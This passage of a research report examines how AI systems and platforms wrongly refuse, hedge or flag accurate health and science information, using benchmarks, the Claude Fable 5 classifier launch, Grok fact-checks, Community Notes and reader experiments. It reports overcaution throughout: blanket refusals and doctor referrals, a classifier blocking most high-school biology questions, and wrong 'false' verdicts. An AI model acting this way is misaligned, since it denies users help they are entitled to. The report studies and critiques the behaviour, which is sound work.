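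Zhang and colleagues had Grok-4 judge whether each reply was safe and how fully it addressed the request. The safe completion rate is the share of replies that were safe and at least partly answered the question. On the hard set, Qwen-Max reached about 70% while refusing almost nothing, so roughly 30% of its replies were unsafe or unhelpful without being refusals. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 7% of the prompts but had a safe completion rate below 10%. Meditron-7B would have ranked among the best models on a test that counted only refusals.

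GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had high rates of both refusal and safe completion, which seems contradictory. This is probably because the researchers detected refusals by searching for certain keywords. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives useful general guidance could count as both. GPT-5's refusal rate of 67% may therefore include many replies that would have given people some of what they needed.

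Safe completion is the better measure of what a user loses, but these scores don't measure medical accuracy. Grok-4 judged the replies on safety and helpfulness and was not asked to verify the facts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

### Advice to see a doctor

AI systems can also be cautious in ways softer than refusal, and in health answers the most common is probably recommending a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. The questions came from online consultation services, and all the patients had undiagnosed symptoms that they had not yet seen anyone about in person.

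A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o then rated the strongest caution in each of the 908 replies on a five-point scale:

1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor".
3. Advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse.
4. Advice to see a doctor, without conditions.
5. Advice to seek care urgently.

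About 97% of the replies advised consulting a professional, and the advice was stronger for more urgent questions. Only four of the 160 replies to high-urgency questions scored below 4, so the models rarely made the more dangerous mistake of advising too weakly when a question was urgent.

The models were less discriminating with low-urgency questions. The raters defined these as questions for which online advice is enough at first, so a score of 3 would usually be appropriate. But only 27 of GPT-4o's replies scored below 4, and two of those answered high-urgency questions, so GPT-4o gave at least 52 of the 77 low-urgency patients an unconditional or urgent referral. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54 for Grok 3, but only 20 for DeepSeek V3. Claude Sonnet 4 told nine of the low-urgency patients to seek care urgently.

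Those minimums may be somewhat too high. Doctors who rated a subset of the replies assigned category 3 more often than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o may have scored some conditional referrals as unconditional.

A referral withholds less from the reader than a refusal does. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest caution in each reply, so a reply with a score of 4 could also contain complete and correct instructions for treating a rash at home. They did not assess whether the advice was accurate. Unnecessary referrals can waste appointments, but they do not alone cast doubt on what an expert would say. A referral becomes an unwarranted hedge if it replaces an answer the model could have given, or if it makes safe self-care sound risky.

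### Omissions

NOHARM, a benchmark based on real cases in which primary-care doctors consulted specialists, found that 76.6% of AI models' errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed, such as a test or a follow-up visit.

These omissions may have causes other than excessive caution. In the isotretinoin advice that Ryan and colleagues' pharmacists reviewed, GPT-4o understated the importance of folic acid, but nothing suggests that it treated folic acid as unproven. The model may have lacked the relevant information or failed to apply it to the case. An omission is a hedge only if the model withholds a recommendation because it overestimates the uncertainty or the danger, for instance by replacing "start this drug today" with "discuss your options with your doctor".

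A follow-up question could help separate oversights from false rejections. If a model left out a blood test but answers yes when asked whether the patient needs one, it probably overlooked the test. If it answers that the evidence for the test is weak, and specialists disagree with that assessment, the answer is a false rejection. The 76.6% figure includes both cases, so it does not measure the rate of unwarranted hedging.

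### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of a developer choosing to over-refuse. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it extended the block to most questions about biology and chemistry, which it rerouted to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, the company asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. That skill is useful for treating inherited diseases,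 but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

An unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how the broad block affected ordinary questions. It tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question ran in a separate session, with an instruction to reply with a single letter.

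| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43 of 120** | **0 of 120** |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore an energy store after intense exercise. No plausible attacker needs help with either. Opus 4.8 answered every question in the same set-up, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards, not the test software.

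The headline rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, because half of them had nothing to do with biology, chemistry or medicine. In high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, the classifier blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%. It blocked high-school biology more often than virology, a difference the report also emphasises, but with only 15 questions in each subject, this could easily be due to chance. The finding that it blocked most basic biology questions is much firmer, because 15 blocks out of 15 imply a true rate of at least about 78% for questions of that kind.

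The effect of a block on the user depended on the product. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message and no answer. According to the report, a single error of this kind could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. In Anthropic's chat apps, a student with the same question would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, which is easily good enough for high-school biology.

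A question about a virus that moves a conversation to a weaker model can also affect unrelated questions that follow it. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original question can then trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

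### The safety margin and the August rewrite

Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It wants the classifier to block the first two. The classifier also blocks the third group as a safety margin, because some dangerous requests might otherwise get through. At launch the margin was wide enough to include requests that were almost certainly harmless. The cost threshold can justify this choice if misuse would be catastrophic.

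In early August, Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution, to describe harmless uses in detail. Staff retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now get through, as should more of health professionals' clinical questions.

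The company reported that biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its own tests. If the new rules are right and the new classifier misses few dangerous requests, at least 85% of the original biology blocks in those tests were unnecessary. That share of wrong flags is far higher than the 39% in Masimov and colleagues' audit of a cardiology fact-checker.

An 85% reduction does not show how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks. If the same reduction applied to the exam questions in the independent probe, the share blocked in the three ordinary subjects would fall from 71% to about 11%, or five questions in 45. This is a rough guess, since the two sets of questions probably differ. The announcement also did not include before-and-after figures for the dangerous requests that the classifier catches, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better separation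 of harmless and dangerous requests and how much from a more lenient cut-off.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* quotes an observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also says that before the update, users had reported harmless requests stopping some sessions mid-task. These are anecdotes, but they fit the probe's results.

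### What stayed blocked

Professional research remained largely off limits. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer or a poisoner could ask to study such a venom, and their requests might be worded identically.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the categories its rules are meant to cover. A vaccine researcher's ordinary question about growing a virus falls inside them, so blocking it counts as a success even though the researcher means no harm. The company's false-positive figures therefore leave out much of the loss to specialists. Measuring that loss would require counting every blocked request from legitimate scientists, including those the rules deliberately cover.

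The remedy for these users is to check the person instead of the question, as Anthropic does in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Dangerous intentions should be much rarer among vetted scientists than among anonymous users, so the same question carries less risk when a vetted scientist asks it.

Anthropic's access programme for its strongest models, which it was developing with the US government, began slowly. By August 27, when Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it had enrolled the programme's first participants, but researchers in biology and chemistry with these subscriptions could still use only the weaker Opus-class models for their work. In September, access to the stronger Mythos 5.1 was still limited to some US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Life scientists can now apply for access to its successor, according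 to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetting does little for students or small foreign laboratories that cannot pass it, and some scientists have complained about losing access.

### Later models

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the August safeguards. Anthropic says these cut blocks on harmless requests about basic biology and medicine by 85%, a slightly different description from the one in its August announcement. Research questions still went to an Opus model. Anthropic still warns that Fable 5.2, released in November, will switch to another model for a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, and it does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology or drug development.

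Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This tiny gap is an average over all the tasks, and a biologist might see a much larger one. Fable 5.2's score also includes tasks that the weaker model completed after a block, so the gap measures lost performance, not how often the classifier intervened.

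The weaker model can also refuse, because Opus models have their own safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused Joshua Quick's question about saponin. If both models block a request, the user has to rephrase it or give up.

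## What platform records show about accurate claims that are doubted or labelled

Social media records can show which accurate claims people doubt in everyday life and which ones platforms label or remove. Benchmark results cannot show this, because researchers choose the claims. Most of the records concern ordinary users' posts, but a few involve leading medical publishers.

### What people ask Grok to check

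Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer in about a minute. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 of these requests, a 10% random sample from January and February 2026. They dropped requests about deleted posts and about replies inside conversations, which left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. When Claude and a human coder both classified an answer as either true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time.

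Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. Of all the posts that got an answer, it rated 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20%, and gave no verdict on 2%. Some users tag Grok only to mock the poster, but excluding requests that looked insincere raised the share rated true only from 51.4% to 53.2%.

If Grok was right, the posts people doubted were about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers seldom help people who doubt accurate posts. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations rated a claim true. Those organisations choose their own claims and presumably look for ones that seem wrong. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers, rated 74% of the claims it checked true.

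### How reliable Grok's verdicts are

Wack and Warren had a second AI system, Perplexity, search the web and judge the posts behind 600 of the requests without seeing Grok's answers. The table leaves out the 78 cases in which Perplexity gave no definite verdict.

| Grok's verdict | Perplexity judged the post accurate | Perplexity judged the post inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 149 (84%) | 28 (16%) |
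| False | 36 (20%) | 142 (80%) |
| Mixed | 100 (60%) | 67 (40%) |

The disagreements between Grok and Perplexity largely cancel out. If Perplexity's judgements were the reference standard, about 53% of the posts with a definite verdict would be accurate, close to Grok's 51%. The finding that about half of doubted posts are accurate is therefore more reliable than any single verdict from Grok.

The same figures give a rough false rejection rate for Grok. If the sample's proportions hold for all the posts Grok assessed, it rated about 14% of the accurate ones false and gave a mixed verdict on another 22%. One in five of its "false" verdicts was wrong.

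These estimates could be too high. Perplexity was told to judge only a post's central claim and to overlook loose wording and missing context, so many of Grok's mixed verdicts may have been fair. The comparison also counts Perplexity's mistakes against Grok. The estimates could also be too low, because the comparison misses any accurate claim that both systems reject.

Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues, who hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, an earlier version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so they were a weak reference standard for posts of this kind.

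### Notes that X does not display

X also has a crowdsourced fact-checking system, Community Notes. Contributors write short notes on posts and classify each post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the notes, and an algorithm combines the ratings. Notes rated "Helpful" by the algorithm appear under the post.

Wack and Warren found that X's public scoring code allows a Community Note to earn "Helpful" status only if it calls a post misleading. The code screens out "not misleading" notes before it assigns that status, but its rules for rejecting poor notes apply to both kinds.

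X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, saying that raters often found them unnecessary. It later restored every status except "Helpful", which it plans to restore too, according to its documentation. The original reason looks weak, because in 2022 raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 11% of their unfavourable ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49% for notes that called a post misleading.

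Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming the questioned posts, more than a quarter of all notes on those posts. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that didn't confirm the posts (61% of ratings against 50%).

This seems like a strong case for displaying them, but many of the notes vouched for posts that Grok rejected.

| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
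| Number of posts | 9,785 | 9,257 |
| Posts with no note of any kind | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Posts displaying a note that calls them misleading | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Confirming notes written | 1,046 | 1,037 |
| Ratings of confirming notes that were "Helpful" | 59% | 62% |

Contributors confirmed posts that Grok judged true and posts that it judged false about equally often, and raters slightly preferred the confirming notes on posts judged false. If X displayed every popular confirming note, it would endorse many false claims. X's algorithm does more than count favourable ratings, so it might separate good confirmations from bad ones better than the raw shares do. Wack and Warren suggest that X test confirming notes under the same standards of evidence and agreement as other notes. Survey experiments suggest that confirming a true claim can strengthen belief in it.

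### Accurate posts that carried a note

Of the 29,294 questioned posts, 968 (3.3%) displayed a Community Note. On those posts, the first note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. An accurate post that people doubt therefore usually gets no help from Community Notes, and is rarely wrongly flagged.

Of the posts that Grok judged true, 152 had a displayed note calling them misleading. If Grok were always right, about 19% of the displayed notes on posts with a definite verdict would be wrong, but Grok probably makes mistakes. The comparison with Perplexity suggests that 16% of the posts Grok judged true were false. If so, and if notes appeared on 7% of those false posts, as they did on the posts Grok judged false, then about 108 of the 152 notes would have been correct.

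The content of the notes fits this estimate. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, classified the 171 notes displayed on the 152 posts, and no human checked the results. It classified 98 notes as disputing the post's central claim. Another 64 accepted or didn't address the central claim, but objected to what the post implied, missing context, a side detail, or a fact that had since changed. One of these 64 notes included the words "the core story is true" and then corrected two details.

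The results for health and science are similar, but they rest on few posts. Grok judged 49.6% of the 723 questioned health posts true, and 58.3% of the 322 questioned posts on science, climate and the environment. A note calling the post misleading appeared on 3.3% of the health posts it judged true and 3.8% of the science posts, about twice the overall rate of 1.6%. These percentages probably represent about eight health posts and five science posts, which is too few to show that accurate posts on these subjects are at special risk. Wack and Warren sorted posts by keywords such as "cancer" and "drug", so the health group may also include posts about drug crime, and the people who wrote the health posts were not necessarily specialists.

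### The BMJ and the "missing context" label

The best-documented dispute between a medical journal and a platform began on November 2, 2021, when *The BMJ* published a report by the journalist Paul Thacker on Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. A former employee, Brook Jackson, had supplied evidence that Ventavia monitored patients poorly, kept careless records and may have let staff learn who had received the vaccine.

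On November 10, Lead Stories, a company Facebook paid to check facts, published an article disputing the report's significance and rated the report "missing context". Coombes and Davies (2022) write in *Facebook versus the BMJ* that Facebook attached a notice that the information could mislead people, and warned that anyone who repeatedly shared "false information" might see their posts moved down the news feed. Some readers said they couldn't share the report. The administrators of one private group got a message that a post linking to the report was "partly false".

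Staff at Lead Stories made the original judgement. Meta, Facebook's owner, gave them lists of posts that its systems or users had flagged as potentially false, but they decided what to check and how to rate it. Meta's systems then spread the consequences across the platform and in one respect made them worse, by using "partly false", a separate and more serious rating that Lead Stories had chosen not to use. Lead Stories' editor-in-chief, Alan Duke, told the journal that Facebook's messages could sound "overly aggressive and scary" and that Lead Stories had no power to change them.

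*The BMJ* asked Lead Stories to withdraw its article, but Lead Stories refused. On December 17, the journal's editors published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". Meta replied that publishers must appeal to the fact-checker. The journal then appealed to Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions. According to Coombes and Davies's *In trying to tackle fake news, Facebook is cracking down* (2022), the Board declined because its remit did not cover fact-checking labels. This left Lead Stories, which had made the disputed judgement, as the only organisation willing to hear the appeal.

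It is uncertain how much the label reduced the report's audience. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, maintains that "missing context" was the lightest measure Facebook had and did not restrict traffic. But the digital rights group EFF points to a temporary policy under which Facebook reduced the distribution of COVID-19 posts with that rating. The report still drew more than 3.5 million hits, and no one has published an estimate of what it would have drawn without the label. *Viral Suppression*, by a professor of science policy at University College London, reports Coombes as saying that the labels had damaged the journal's reputation.

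### Lead Stories' defence

Lead Stories did not claim that the report contained a false statement. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) argues that true facts can create a false impression. In its example, readers might take a man seen with an axe near a deadly fire for a murderer until they learn that he is a firefighter.

Many readers did draw false conclusions from the report. The official account of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine told its followers that Pfizer itself had falsified data. A French politician called for suspending Pfizer's vaccine, and anti-vaccine websites republished the article or used it to allege fraud. Miller argues that the headline should have mentioned that the problems concerned three of 153 sites. He also objects that the journal published the accusations without giving Pfizer, Ventavia or the US drug regulator a chance to respond. Miguel Hernán, a Harvard epidemiologist,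 said the problems had probably made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

These are good reasons for adding context, and the National Academies' definition of misinformation covers false implications as well as false statements. But Lead Stories also weakened its own case. It called *The BMJ* a "news blog", put its article at a web address containing "hoax-alert", and criticised Jackson for not expressing "unreserved support" for COVID vaccines, which has no bearing on whether her documents were genuine. Its headline denied that the report had revealed "disqualifying" flaws, although the journal had never said that the flaws invalidated the trial. *Viral Suppression* observes, however, that the journal had not discouraged that reading.

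The message "This could mislead people" was true, as the reactions had already shown, but "Partly false" was a false rejection because no one had identified a false claim. A specialist whose article carried either message could reasonably feel accused of spreading misinformation. A label reading "these problems affected three of 153 trial sites" would have corrected the misreading without casting doubt on the reporting.

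In January 2025, Meta decided to replace independent fact-checkers in the United States with a notes system like X's, as Lacourt (2025) reports in *[US] Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*. Fact-checkers in the European Union can still apply the "missing context" rating. According to disinfocode.eu, Meta prohibits advertisements containing content with that rating, so a journal could not pay to promote an accurate article that had received it.

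### True stories that discourage vaccination

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines, including accurate but misleading stories, affected 233 million US Facebook users in early 2021. They defined a story's impact as its persuasiveness combined with the number of people who saw it.

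In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, the researchers showed people headlines from 130 stories and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on features such as plausibility. The feature that best predicted the effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. The researchers used this result to predict the effect of all 13,206 links, then combined the predictions with Facebook's figures on how many people had seen each link.

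| | Links flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The unflagged stories did an estimated 46 or so times as much damage as the flagged ones. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline was about a healthy doctor's death two weeks after a COVID vaccination. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that it had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the story.

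Allen and colleagues estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this unflagged content, a rough extrapolation from what people said they intended to do. Flagged falsehoods may have done little damage partly because Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false. If so, the ratio of 46 is a poor guide to what would happen if Facebook stopped doing this.

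The harm from wrongly flagging an accurate claim is net of any harm the claim would have caused if let through. If a true headline would persuade thousands of people to avoid a useful vaccine, flagging it could do more good than harm. A system that judged only whether sentences were true would miss the harm such a headline can do.

A developer should still be wary of training a system to flag whatever lowers vaccination intentions. The study counts every such drop as damage, and its best predictor of a drop is whether a headline suggests harm. A scientist's accurate warning about a side effect would also suggest harm. The study did not measure what readers gain from such a warning. A platform that suppressed it would leave patients less safe and give them good reason to distrust later reassurances.

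Adding the missing fact is usually safer. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives the example of a true 2020 story about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. She notes that the headline didn't say there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Including the number would have prevented much of the misunderstanding, as with the three of 153 trial sites. Allen also suggests that platforms first review posts from the accounts with the most followers, where a misleading headline does the most damage.

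### How often Meta removes content by mistake

During the pandemic, Meta removed a claim about COVID-19 if public health authorities had concluded that it was false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. By 2022 it had listed about 80 such claims, including that vaccines cause magnetism. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* reports that Meta removed 27 million items under this policy between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal.

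The restored items amount to 4.8% of the removals. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, since many people never appeal. But some of the restored items may have been jokes, opinions, or posts that quoted a myth to rebut it, rather than accurate claims.

The Board also criticised Meta for not asking the health authorities to re-evaluate the claims on the list. An enforcement system that applies such a list perfectly can still remove an accurate post once the evidence has changed, just as a model with old training data can.

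Meta has since published error rates for its enforcement as a whole. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By mid-2026 the figure was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These rates are shares of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also measures mistakes as a share of everything people posted, and puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% for that quarter. With hundreds of billions of items posted, even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean tens of millions of mistakes in three months.

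These percentages combine health with nudity, violence, drug sales and everything else that Meta prohibits, so none of them is an error rate for health claims. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers judge a sample of removed items against the company's own rules. If a rule wrongly bans an accurate claim, removing that claim counts as correct.

Two cases show how accurate medical content can be subjected to rules designed for something else, or to enforcement that nobody explains. Instagram removed a breast cancer awareness post in 2020 after an automated system applied its nudity rule. Nobody questioned the post's accuracy, and better medical knowledge would not have helped the system. Bickert (2021), in *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions*, concedes that the post broke no rule and the company removed it in error.

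In the autumn of 2021, Instagram users who tried to tag Cochrane saw a warning that it had repeatedly posted false content about COVID-19 or vaccines. Cochrane suspected that someone had reported it over its review of ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug that repeatedly failed in trials against COVID-19, and that an automated system had then restricted its account by mistake. Instagram eventually lifted the restriction without giving a reason, so the suspicion remains unconfirmed. Lead Stories also thought the block was probably wrong and had alerted Meta to it.

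Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, also handles disputes over health information. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* says more than three-quarters of the Centre's decisions went against the platforms. That share is far above Meta's own error rates, but people appeal only the decisions they object to, and the Centre rules for the user by default if a platform fails to send the content.

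EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that automated scans for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes". In January 2025, Meta began to focus those scans on serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, and to rely more on users' reports for the rest. It also uses language models to clear harmless posts from the queue for human review, and plans to have such models do more of the enforcement over the next few years. Misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm is still subject to removal, so these models may increasingly decide which health claims stay up.

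## Experiments on how readers respond to wrong flags

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how readers respond. They may stop believing the flagged claim, become more doubtful of accurate claims in general, or lose trust in whoever issued the flag. In experiments, wrong AI verdicts have reduced belief in the flagged claim. The evidence that readers come to doubt accurate claims in general is from studies of human fact-checks, media-literacy tips and generic warnings. Studies of trust in AI have mostly involved mistakes other than wrong flags.

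### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans. The researchers publicly registered their predictions and most of their analysis plan beforehand. Every participant saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

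A control group saw only the headlines. Some participants also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person. GPT-3.5 generated the assessments in early 2023 in reply to a simple question about whether the headline was likely to be true.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
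| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT labeled 90% of the false headlines as false but only 15% of the true ones as true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses these data, reports ChatGPT's accuracy as 52%, counting "unsure" answers as wrong.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among participants who always saw ChatGPT's assessments than in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

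The experiment did not compare human and AI fact-checks on equal terms. The human fact-checks gave a clear, correct verdict on every headline and said whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT gave a clear, correct verdict on only 21 of the 40. The researchers added the human fact-checks a year later, at the request of reviewers. An AI system that gave clear, correct verdicts on all 40 headlines might have done just as well.

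The share of readers who believed the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Belief did not change significantly in the 13 true headlines it was unsure about or the 18 false headlines it correctly called false. Readers may already have doubted most of the false headlines, since the human fact-checks hardly changed belief in them either.

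These comparisons were exploratory, and four headlines are too few to reliably estimate how strongly readers respond to wrong flags in general. The results also come from an old model judging news that was often too recent to be in its training data.

Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments, those who looked were 17 points less likely than those who didn't to believe true headlines it had wrongly flagged, but 29 points more likely to believe false headlines it had correctly identified. Some readers clearly ignored the assessments. Because people chose which ones to open, these gaps may reflect opinions they already held.

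### A newer chatbot with web search

A more recent study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), suggests that AI fact-checks now help readers on average, but that wrong ones still do harm. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It had two versions, one using left-leaning sources and the other right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

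The chatbots confirmed 80–91% of true headlines, depending on the version and the experiment, and rejected 85–91% of false ones. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, experiment 1 | True headlines, experiment 2 | False headlines, experiment 1 | False headlines, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
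| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |

A wrong flag on a true headline lowered trust in it by about as much as a correct confirmation raised trust. Because the chatbots were usually right, the benefit outweighed the harm. If a chatbot called 10% of true headlines false and confirmed the rest, average trust in true headlines would still rise by about 0.7 points.

The figures also roughly estimate the two costs in the threshold formula. In the first experiment, readers trusted a true headline 1.89 points less after a wrong flag than after a correct confirmation, and trusted a false headline 1.23 points more after an endorsement than after a correct rejection. In the second experiment, the differences were 2.11 and 1.12 points. If a point of trust matters equally in both directions, a chatbot should call a headline false only when it is at least 61% likely to be false based on the first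 experiment, or 65% based on the second.

"Unverifiable" verdicts had less predictable effects. In the first experiment, such a verdict did 83% of the harm of a wrong flag when the headline was true, and 24% of the harm of a false acceptance when it was false. Abstaining is never worthwhile when these two figures add up to more than 100%, as they slightly did here. In the second experiment they were 43% and 17%, so abstaining could be worthwhile. Not all of these changes were statistically significant, and the effect on true headlines reversed direction, so a developer should not assume that readers treat an "unverifiable" verdict as neutral.

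He and colleagues did not assign wrong verdicts at random. The chatbots erred on particular headlines, perhaps those with confusing coverage, and readers might have come to doubt these headlines after any search. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. DeVerna and colleagues' experiment is stronger on this point because it compared people who saw a wrong verdict with people who saw the same headline without one. Each study has a serious weakness, but both found that people believed or trusted accurate news less after an AI system called it false.

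The chatbots' politics made little difference to readers, who mostly followed even those they considered politically distant. He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which warnings attributed to AI reduced trust in the news more than warnings from other sources did, among people with little trust in news organisations. A wrong AI flag could therefore influence readers who would ignore the same flag from a journalist.

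Other AI experiments have found benefits too. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalized replies from an AI bot shifted their ratings towards the accurate answer by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.1 in the control group.

### Low confidence in a correct drug dose

Most of these experiments used political headlines, but *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) included a medical question about the usual dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering this question, a gardening question or a physics problem. For the labetalol question, some participants saw the correct starting dose, 100 mg twice a day, and others saw 500 mg. Most screenshots also expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage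 or a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree on this information".

Marking the correct dose as low-confidence is an unwarranted hedge. Participants who saw a confidence cue on any topic rated accuracy at an average of 3.62 out of 5 when the cue was low-confidence and 3.77 when it was high-confidence. Wrong answers averaged almost exactly 3.62 and right answers almost exactly 3.77, so the cue affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

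The cue's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, or between the medical question and the others. A low-confidence cue made readers somewhat more doubtful but not noticeably better at spotting mistakes. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar problem, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of AI answers stopped people from relying on some wrong answers but also led them to reject more correct ones.

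The effects were small, and participants rated a screenshot, not whether they would take a drug. They also judged a chatbot's confidence in its own answer rather than its doubts about a doctor's advice. Someone whose doctor has already prescribed a dose might give a chatbot's doubts less weight, or might phone the surgery to check.

### Readers' doubts and the value of confirmation

Readers tend to be a little too sceptical before they see any flag. Pfänder and Altay pooled experiments from 40 countries in which people rated the accuracy of news from 0 to 1. The unweighted average score was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Perfect judges would have given scores of 1 and 0, so readers were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. In the full analysis, the gap between the two errors was 0.32 standard deviations, small compared with the 1.12 standard deviations by which people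 rated true news above false news.

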